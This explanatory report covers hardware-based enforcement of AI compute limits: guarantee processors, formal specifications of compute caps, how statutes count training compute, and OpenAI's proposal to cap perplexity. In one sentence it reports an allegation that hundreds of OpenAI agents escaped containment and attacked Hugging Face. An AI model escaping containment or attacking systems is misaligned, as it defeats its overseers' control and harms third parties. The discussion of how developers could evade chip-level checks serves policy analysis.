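# Formally specifying compute limits and usage rules for verified enforcement on AI chips

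## What the guarantee processor does and what a proof about its code covers

Hardware-enabled governance of AI is a family of proposals for using devices inside or next to AI chips to check, and in some versions restrict, what people do with the chips. The proposals focus on large data centres because the most capable AI models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies design or make. One version puts the rule into a small separate processor, whose program could be simple enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it meets its written specification.

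A rule might forbid training any model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. To enforce it, an engineer might write a program that counts the operations a chip performs and halts the chip once the total passes 10^26, unless the chip holds a valid licence. Even if the program were proved to have no bugs, it would never stop anyone, because an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, would need about three thousand years to perform 10^26 operations. Developers reach such totals by running many thousands of chips together, so no single chip comes near the limit.

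A better program would add up the totals of every chip in the run. But a developer could halt the run below the limit and later resume from the saved model as if it were a new project. The chips might also supply false totals, or part of the work might happen on chips without a guarantee processor. In each of these cases, the code behaves as proved, but the developer still gets an unlicensed model above the limit.

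### Weights, passes and operations

An accelerator, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. A model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. In the forward pass, the accelerator takes an input, such as text, multiplies it by each layer's weights in turn, and produces an output, such as a probability for each possible next word.

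After the forward pass, the training program measures how far the output is from the right answer. The backward pass then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The program shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the whole process over an enormous body of text. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Inference runs a model with fixed weights, so it needs only the forward pass. Training and inference both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so a single chip's arithmetic is only weak evidence of which one is running.

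A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measure the total amount of work, while FLOP per second measures speed. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 3,200 years on one chip and twelve days on 100,000 chips. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Clusters of that size exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware of a typical frontier developer at more than 100,000 H100s.

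The chips in a cluster divide the work and keep exchanging intermediate results. An H100 reads its own high-bandwidth memory at about 3 terabytes per second. It exchanges data with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink at up to 900 gigabytes per second, and with the wider network at about 128 gigabytes per second. These speeds determine how much data a guarantee processor on each path would have to handle.

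### The processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) presented the idea of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, and set two conditions for it. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Decision-makers should also be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The first use the memo lists is a limit on the total FLOP of a training run.

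*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the fullest engineering treatment. Its design centres on the guarantee processor, which collects readings from the accelerator, runs the policy code on them, and then either signs a certificate that the use complied with the rule or restricts the accelerator. Because the check happens on the device, the developer need not show model details to an auditor. The processor can be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, and its makers could publish the whole design without revealing trade secrets. Outsiders could then compare the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's answer. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 computing units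 on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it could spot-check the accelerator's results.

A secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves traces that an inspector can find later. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a fine conducting mesh whose resistance changes when it is cut, and permanently disables the accelerator before the intruder can reach the guarantee processor. It could do this by using a stored electrical charge to burn out critical circuits. Comparable enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices, but those do not have to shed the 1,200 watts of heat that a single accelerator can produce. Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers could probably defeat the best enclosures available now, and they find it hard to say what that would cost per device, which is the cost that matters most to an attacker who needs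 thousands of chips.

The guarantee processor's position determines how much it can observe. In the interlock arrangement, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that it can read. The accelerator can then remain a black box, and nobody has to trust its maker. However, this arrangement reduces speed. The design needs encrypted traffic so that processors can authenticate each other's messages. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this encryption would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of an H100's for its connection to the wider network, 3% for NVLink and 11% for its memory. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 such mechanisms, calls the slowdown from passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor an open engineering question.

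A cheaper interlock would replace the network card, which data-centre operators already swap for their own versions. It could be added to existing accelerators, but it would miss a lot of data because accelerators in the same rack communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the card. The card can partly make up for this by reading the accelerator's memory directly.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes an alternative to FlexHEG that replaces the single processor with thousands of small security blocks spread through each accelerator. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and disables essential circuits when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, though each is exposed on the chip's surface. The allowance measures how much a chip has run but not what it ran.

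Reporting past use and restricting future use make different demands on the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues make the same distinction between mechanisms that give outsiders visibility and mechanisms that enforce a rule. For a report, the processor only has to produce a record that is hard to fake, and a tamper-evident enclosure is enough because breaking it would expose an owner who wants to cheat unnoticed. Software can already do some of this with the security features of existing processors, but the owner can still run another program that keeps no record. A restriction has to hold even against an owner who no longer cares about being discovered, such as a state that has decided to leave a treaty. The processor must therefore be able to stop the accelerator, and the enclosure must disable the chip if someone forces it open.

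The example rule is a restriction because it requires the licence before the total passes 10^26. A system that could only report would establish the breach after the model already existed. The 2024 memo argues for enforcement on the chip for this reason, since penalties after the fact may come too late if the harm is catastrophic.

### What the processor can observe

Petrie and Aarne list five sources of data. The table gives what each one shows and what could make it misleading, along with Ansari's points about performance counters and power.

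| Source | What it shows | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Weights and intermediate results; allows snapshots for a later audit | A read that travels through several other components can return forged data |
| Instructions | The small programs (kernels) that the accelerator receives | Useful only if the accelerator really executes what it receives |
| Network traffic | Which chips work together and what data they exchange | Shows little of the work done inside each chip; needs authentication between processors |
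| Performance counters | Operations, memory accesses and link use, as the chip itself counts them | Firmware can reach them, and Nvidia designed them for debugging |
| Power draw | Overall activity and some signs of the type of work | Hard to fake without physical changes, but cannot by itself separate AI training from other heavy computing |

For a compute cap, performance counters come closest to measuring the quantity in the rule, and H100s already have them, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against an adversary. Power readings are much harder to falsify but only loosely related to the number of operations. Petrie and Aarne propose combining sources, so that a cheater has to falsify all of them consistently, and taking the readings inside the enclosure. The developer could also state each step of the computation and let the processor recompute a random sample.

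The rule limits the operations used to produce a model, but every reading in the table describes a chip or a link, so even perfect readings from one accelerator are not enough to check the rule. To work out a model's total, the guarantee processors have to share their counts and track how data moved between chips. They also need some account of the data that came in from outside, which might contain the results of earlier training.

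### What the proof establishes

In formal verification, a specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs are acceptable for each possible input to a program. The engineer writes the program and then a proof that its output is acceptable for every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. Separate software usually checks the proof step by step.

Counting operations gives a simple example of the difference. Programs commonly store whole numbers in 64 binary digits, which can represent values up to about 1.8 × 10^19. A 64-bit counter on a chip performing 10^15 operations per second would overflow after roughly five hours and start again from zero, so its total would never reach 10^26. A test lasting ten minutes would show nothing wrong. An attempt to prove that the program halts the chip at every total above 10^26 would fail, and the failure would lead the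 engineer to the overflow. (Petrie and Aarne set aside 12 bytes, or 96 binary digits, for each accelerator's count, which is ample.)

Proofs of this kind are practical for small, critical programs. Davidad, a formal verification researcher, says in his talk *flexHEG* that HACMS, a project of the US military research agency DARPA, showed in the 2010s that engineers can build software systems with no exploitable bugs "in the software domain". According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia also appears to have formally verified security logic on control processors inside its GPUs. A guarantee processor's policy code, or at least the part that compares a total with a limit and checks a licence, looks like a reasonable candidate for such a proof.

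It helps to write down what such a proof would say. Let r stand for the readings that reach the processor, P(r) for the decision of the policy code, and S(r, d) for the specification, that is, the statement that decision d is acceptable given readings r. The proof establishes:

for every r, S(r, P(r)).

The regulator wants something else. Let w stand for what actually happens in the world, including every chip that took part and every file that anyone carried in, and let I(w) mean that the intended rule was obeyed. The processor never receives w. It receives obs(w), the readings that w happens to produce. To get from the proof to the rule, somebody has to show in addition:

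for every w that can occur, if S(obs(w), P(obs(w))), then I(w).

The proof about the code does not support this second statement, which is false in all the failures at the start of this section. With one counter per chip, the specification did not match the intended rule because it left out the sum over chips. The resumed run is the same kind of failure if the specification treats each run as a new model. With forged totals, the readings do not match what happened in the world, and operations on chips without a guarantee processor produce no readings at all. Errors can therefore arise in two places outside the program, between the intended rule and the specification and between the world and the readings. The proof covers only the step from readings to decision.

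Even that link depends on the hardware, because a proof about code assumes that each instruction does what the manual says. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply while a chip checks a cryptographic signature, so that the chip accepts a false signature even though the code is correct. Some proofs also cover the processor's design, but none can rule out an attack by someone with physical access and the right equipment, which is why protection depends so heavily on the enclosure.

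Researchers have tended to work on separate links of the chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification for international agreements, assesses only the technical mechanisms, not the rules or the institutions that enforce them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a device that taps a cluster's network cables to collect evidence of how the cluster is used. It leaves open which workloads a regulator should allow and how to check that a declared workload (one whose steps the operator has stated) complies. Dividing the work is a sensible way to make progress on hard components, but readers can mistake a convincing result about one link for a result about the whole chain, especially when it is described as "verified".

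### Where things stand in December 2026

No publicly documented data-centre accelerator enforces a compute cap, a ban on training or a limit on cluster size. Ansari's April 2026 review rates on-chip metering of operations as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes. The ratings are based on published work, so they would miss a private effort inside a chip company. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) likewise describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that nobody could yet build from. The 2024 memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes of the whole system by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements, but this is far less than an interlock in a sealed enclosure.

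NVIDIA, the largest chip designer, has also objected to part of the idea. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) states that NVIDIA GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

Yet Nvidia once sold chips that enforced a usage rule. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* recounts that the company fitted gaming cards with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed the card down. Nvidia wanted to stop cryptocurrency miners in general from buying up the stock, but the limiter detected only Ethereum mining, and the company dropped it about a month after Ethereum gave up mining on graphics cards. Manufacturers can therefore ship a workload restriction at scale, but this one protected the supply of gaming cards and is no evidence of how a restriction would fare against a state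 or a large AI developer.

The American bills under debate instead concern where chips are. The Chip Security Act is meant to catch smuggling to China and other restricted destinations. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills bound for the Senate version of the annual defence bill. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the final text of the defence bill during December.

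The act is far from a compute rule. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version that a House member from Michigan offered in June, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Inspections, attestations by a trusted company and location checks over the network would all qualify. The text also says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch, to mandate location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, or to apply the requirements to chips inside the United States. The bill as first introduced in May 2025, in the text on congress.wiki, would have had the Commerce Department study methods of workload verification. Huizenga's list of methods to study omits these but allows others that the department finds appropriate.

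Even the location requirement has met resistance. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called such tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, while Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it. Jacob Feldgoise of the research centre CSET says in Tavenner's interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only two methods met his team's standards: physical inspection, and timing how long a signal takes to travel between the chip and trusted servers. Neither method limits the size of the model a chip can train.

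If a manufacturer decided to build a guarantee processor into its accelerators, the change would take years to matter. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that adding it to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years. Drawing on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, they added 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts active work. If work started in January 2027, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in new computing power slowed, because old chips would then keep their share of the total for longer. Ansari cites a separate estimate of 18 months to 4 years of development followed by 4 years of deployment, which overlaps with the upper part of Petrie and Aarne's range.

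Devices added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner but with weaker protection. Older chips also stay in use after newer ones replace them at the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will run for years with limited guarantees or none. Under a rule that limits total operations, an operation on an old chip counts as much as one on a new chip.

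## Choosing the quantity that a rule limits

Most proposals to limit AI aim at dangerous capability, such as a model good enough at biology or at breaking into computers to help someone do great harm. Others aim to slow development until safety research catches up, or to keep advanced AI away from particular users, such as a rival country's military. A guarantee processor cannot detect any of these from a chip. Testers measure capability on the finished model, and they can miss abilities that better prompting or further training would bring out. Most regulators have therefore settled on training compute, the total number of operations used to produce a model, because they can measure it earlier and it roughly tracks what they care about.

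Rules aimed at prohibited users usually limit access to hardware as a proxy. US export controls restrict chips above certain performance levels and, since November 2026, some remote use of them. Ansari points out that these controls assume there are ways to check who uses a chip after its sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but don't provide them.

### The argument over compute as a stand-in

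According to Ansari, advocates of compute rules stress that large training runs are detectable because they need a lot of hardware and power, that governments can deny access to advanced chips, and that operations can be counted. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them at almost no cost.

A developer can also make a fair estimate of a training run's compute before it starts, based on the chosen model size and amount of data. This allows early warning, which a test of the finished model could not give. The EU AI Act relies on such estimates by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold or learning that it will.

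Outsiders can also check the figure, at least roughly. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies already hold enough billing and hardware data to estimate how much compute a customer used, and probably whether the customer was training a model or running one, without seeing the customer's code. The same data would not show what text the model learned from. The burden would fall on the few customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. But according to Ansari, the EU, the US and the UK have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

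The main objection is that the number of operations is weakly linked to danger, and a developer has provided new evidence for this. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably fewer. These models include some that advanced the frontier of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the disclosure and McCandlish's conclusion that a rule based on 10^26 operations alone would miss capable models.

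McCandlish's example is an incident at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Such a threshold left the incident outside regulation. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general alleged that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped containment in July and attacked the platform for more than two days.

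Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's AI law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation look less self-serving, although Anthropic does not know how much compute its rivals use.

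The disclosure also matters for international agreements. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes training after pre-training. Some plans for a treaty would let algorithmic advances become public, assuming that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, inspectors would need to watch much smaller clusters too. A thousand H100s at full speed perform 10^25 operations in under four months. A commenter replying to the post cautions that McCandlish spoke of most models, so Anthropic's largest ones may well exceed 10^26.

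McCandlish still calls compute an important basis of AI development, but proposes that rules also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems right for a law that uses compute as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer files some extra reports. Mistakes are more serious when the chip enforces a cap, because a cap set too low halts harmless runs, and one set too high allows a dangerous model to be trained and certified as compliant.

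### What the laws count

The four main legal texts all use compute as a filter, and none of them caps it. They differ a good deal in which compute counts toward the total.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold for these duties. Under a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes compute from all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

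The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer estimate a model's total training compute from the hardware (the number of chips, the running time and how fully the run used them) or from the model's architecture. They allow an error of about 30%. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

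California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

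A company becomes a frontier developer in California by training a single model above the compute threshold. Anthropic could therefore fall under the law because of its largest model, but the duties that apply to each new frontier model would not apply to its smaller models.

New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model by two thresholds together, 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, also counted as one if its own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

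President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It left the technical details to the Commerce Department. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Ansari credits it with showing that governments can administer compute reporting, though nobody found out how accurately a developer with something to hide would report.

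The table shows what each text's wording implies for the disputed items. For New York, it uses the June 2025 version because of the distillation clause.

| Item | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York, June 2025 | Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 and $100 million | 10^26 (10^23 for biology) |
| Fine-tuning | Counts by name | Counts by name | No rule | No rule |
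| Reinforcement learning | Counts, as an activity that enhances capability | Counts by name | No rule | No rule |
| Synthetic data | Counts by name | No mention | No rule | No rule |
| Distillation | No mention, but generating the teacher's outputs looks like synthetic data | No mention | Separate test: $5 million of compute | No rule |
| Discarded runs | No mention; probably outside | No mention | No rule | No rule |
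| Low-precision arithmetic | Full count, floating-point only | Full count, integers too | Full count, integers too | Full count, integers too |

Discarded runs are hard to classify even under the EU's fairly detailed wording. If a developer abandons a run and deletes the weights, that run did not enhance the final model. But the developer may have learned from it which settings work, so a regulator could reasonably count its compute toward the model's total. None of the statutes specifies whether discarded runs count, and a guarantee processor would need a rule that does.

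Precision, the number of binary digits used to store each number, causes a different problem. Lower precision makes arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. All four texts count each operation once whatever its precision, so switching a run from 16 bits to 8 leaves the developer's total unchanged but roughly halves the chip time. Anyone who estimates compute from the number of chips and days would therefore have to know the precision. The EU's definition also covers only floating-point operations, so its wording excludes integer arithmetic, which the American texts count.

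### One model under several counting rules

An invented model shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that a developer pre-trains a model with 400 billion parameters (weights) on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which developers divide text. The standard estimate is

pre-training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each parameter and token, the forward pass takes about 2 operations, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about 4. Training a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations.

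The developer then uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training program strengthens whatever led to high-scoring ones. An older model with a trillion parameters had written 7.5 trillion tokens of synthetic training text. Writing text needs only forward passes, so the factor is 2 instead of 6, and generating the text took 2 × 10^12 × (7.5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer also used 1.5 × 10^25 operations on runs it abandoned.

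| What the rule counts | Total | Against a limit of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.2 × 10^25 | Under |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning (the items California names) | 9.2 × 10^25 | Under |
| The same plus synthetic data (the items in the EU recital) | 1.07 × 10^26 | Over |
| The same plus discarded runs | 1.22 × 10^26 | Over |

Every row describes the same model. It exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 under every way of counting, but whether it exceeds a limit of 10^26 depends on how the synthetic data is counted. The error that the Commission's guidelines tolerate could also change whether it exceeds 10^26, because 9.2 × 10^25 with a margin of 30% ranges from about 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26.

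A rule must also specify how much of the older model's training compute counts toward the new model's total. If its developer had trained the older model on 20 trillion tokens, that training took 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The new model benefits from some of that compute through the synthetic text. Counting all of it would put almost any model that learned from a large predecessor over the limit, while counting none of it would let developers pass capability from one model to the next with a small fraction of the original compute. New York's 2025 text avoided adding the two totals by giving distilled models a separate and much lower threshold. A processor could apply such a rule only if it had information on which model wrote the training data.

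### How a fixed limit drifts

Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Ansari cites a doubling of frontier training compute about every six months, and reports a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, which would exempt models that have become ordinary. But better algorithms also let developers do more with each operation, so a fixed threshold can miss capable models trained with little compute. Anthropic wants the US threshold lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 for this reason.

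The effect of better algorithms is easy to calculate once someone supplies a rate. Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of C operations produces a model that would have needed

C × g^t

operations at the start. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Eight months corresponds to g ≈ 2.8. Under a cap of 10^26, a developer could after two years build what would have taken 8 × 10^26 when the cap began. At the ends of the interval the multiplier is 3.3 or 28. To hold capability where it was, the regulator would have to lower the cap to about 1.2 × 10^25.

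That estimate predates current training methods, and newer evidence points to faster progress. Epoch AI places models on a common capability scale, combines the trend with data on how much compute each model used, and statistically separates the gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

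OpenAI's own figures for how well its models predict text show a sharper break. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the prediction error of OpenAI's models since 2022. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

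None of these figures can replace g, because capability and prediction error also improve when developers use more compute. But McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain to algorithms, and expects progress to speed up further as AI does more of the algorithm research. If g had risen to 10, a cap would loosen a hundredfold in two years. The tenfold cut that Anthropic recommends would offset about 2.2 years of progress at the older rate, or one year at the faster rate.

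Delay is the worst problem for a cap enforced by chips. Even at the older rate of progress, a cap chosen when work on guarantee processors began would have loosened about 47-fold by the early end of Petrie and Aarne's range for the transition (3.7 years) and about 3,700-fold by the late end (7.9 years). The cap therefore cannot be fixed in the hardware, and it needs a procedure for lowering it after the chips are in use.

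### Perplexity as an alternative

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed limiting a different quantity, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better predictions. The tester takes text the model did not see in training and records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss L is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model predicts the text about as well as someone always guessing between two equally likely tokens.

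In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's scores in November and argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects the next set of new capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. At the pace that Cotra and colleagues measured since February, going from 0.76 to that range takes about five to six months, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

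On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, included the idea in a wider proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

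One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that the limit still applies when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same number of operations, because the loss falls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who makes this point and considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

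Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem with limiting loss is that it describes the model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything that comes afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was the more capable model.

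Kaplan also objects that developers can shift the score by changing how they set up the training or format the test. The laboratories' scores can't yet be compared, because each laboratory measures loss on its own private code. A limit on pre-training alone would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is accelerating AI research.

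In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight models with equally good base predictions, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading laboratories, limiting loss through a perplexity cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result transfers easily, particularly to a world where a cap has made reinforcement learning the main way to improve models. Developers would then put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown could well be smaller.

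Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept most of the criticism but still favour limiting perplexity, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think this party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. They worry more that laboratories would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and could advance quickly once the limit loosened or someone broke it.

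A developer might also cheat on a rule based on perplexity. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it has infinite perplexity on ordinary text because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler versions probably exist, and it may be unclear whether some changes count as cheating. For example, changing how the model divides text into tokens also changes its score.

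Loss would be harder for a guarantee processor to measure than operations, because it cannot be calculated from a running count. The processor would need the model's weights at intervals during training and a test text that the developer had not seen. It would also have to run the model on that text or check that the accelerator had done so correctly. Even if the policy code computed the loss accurately, it could still approve a model that the developer had trained to predict badly.

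## Writing the rule as a formal specification and testing its meaning

Suppose a regulator decides to limit compute and publishes a one-sentence rule: nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to produce a model without a licence. Suppose the regulator has also settled which activities count. An engineer still cannot prove that policy code obeys this rule, because a guarantee processor receives only readings and messages, none of which is labelled "model". The engineer has to restate the rule in terms of those inputs.

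### The parts of a specification

The formal specification of the rule has five parts. The state is what the processor stores, such as a running count and a list of valid licences. The observable events are those the processor can detect, such as a batch of operations on the accelerator, a message from another chip or a tick of its own clock. The controllable events are the observable events it can also block, such as the start of the next batch or the release of data to the network. The invariant is a statement about the state that must remain true after every event. The assumptions are conditions the processor relies on but cannot check, for example that the counters are accurate and that every other chip in the cluster runs the same policy code.

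The simplest version of the cap gives each job its own counter, where a job is whatever the developer submits to the cluster as one run. Let count(j) be the number of operations so far in job j, and let L be the limit, 10^26. Before the accelerator starts a batch of n operations for job j, the policy code applies one test:

start the batch only if count(j) + n ≤ L or job j has a licence; then add n to count(j).

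The invariant is:

for every job j, count(j) ≤ L or job j has a licence.

The invariant holds at the start because every count begins at zero. If it holds before a batch, it also holds afterwards, because the code adds n only when the test succeeds.

The proof is easy because the difficulty lies in defining the rule's terms. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows this with a simpler rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. The formal version matches the rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, and there may be many, some of them obscure. In a compute cap, "operation" has to cover arithmetic done by any unit on the chip, and "job" has to have a definition that the developer cannot change.

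### Three versions of the cap

The job counter fails when a developer splits training across several jobs, because it counts each job separately. A developer could run four jobs of 4 × 10^25 operations, each starting from the weights that the last one saved. The finished weights would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations, 60% more than the limit. The proof would still be correct, since no counter passes 4 × 10^25. Petrie and Aarne describe the same loophole.

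If each chip has a counter for its own operations, the rule doesn't need the word "job" and the chips don't need to exchange messages. If the regulator divides the limit among 100,000 chips, each may perform 10^21 operations. The proof is the same as before, with chips in place of jobs. But the limit now depends on a guess about the number of chips. If the developer spreads the four jobs over 200,000 chips, each chip performs only 8 × 10^20 operations and stays within its share, although the total of 1.6 × 10^26 exceeds the limit of 10^26. The counter also stops permitted work, because a chip that trains one small model after another uses up its share just as quickly. Resetting the counter every month would solve that, but the developer could then continue training the same weights the next month.

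A better version attaches the count to data. Say that operation a feeds operation b if b uses a result of a. For any piece of data d, such as a set of weights, let A(d) be the set of all operations from which a chain of such links leads to d. The invariant is then:

for every piece of data d on any chip, A(d) contains at most L operations or the developer has a licence.

The influence total of d is the size of A(d). In the four-job example, the final weights have all four jobs in their history, so their influence total would be 1.6 × 10^26. The processors would stop the work halfway through the third job, when the total reaches 10^26. Renaming the jobs or adding chips makes no difference, because the definition doesn't depend on job names or the number of chips.

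Because A(d) is a set, shared history counts only once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, continues training it in two separate runs of 10^25 operations each, and averages the two resulting sets of weights. The influence total is 8 × 10^25, whereas adding the totals of the two branches would give 1.4 × 10^26. Petrie and Aarne propose this kind of count, which covers everything that could have contributed to the output, and sketch an algorithm that chips could use to keep it up to date.

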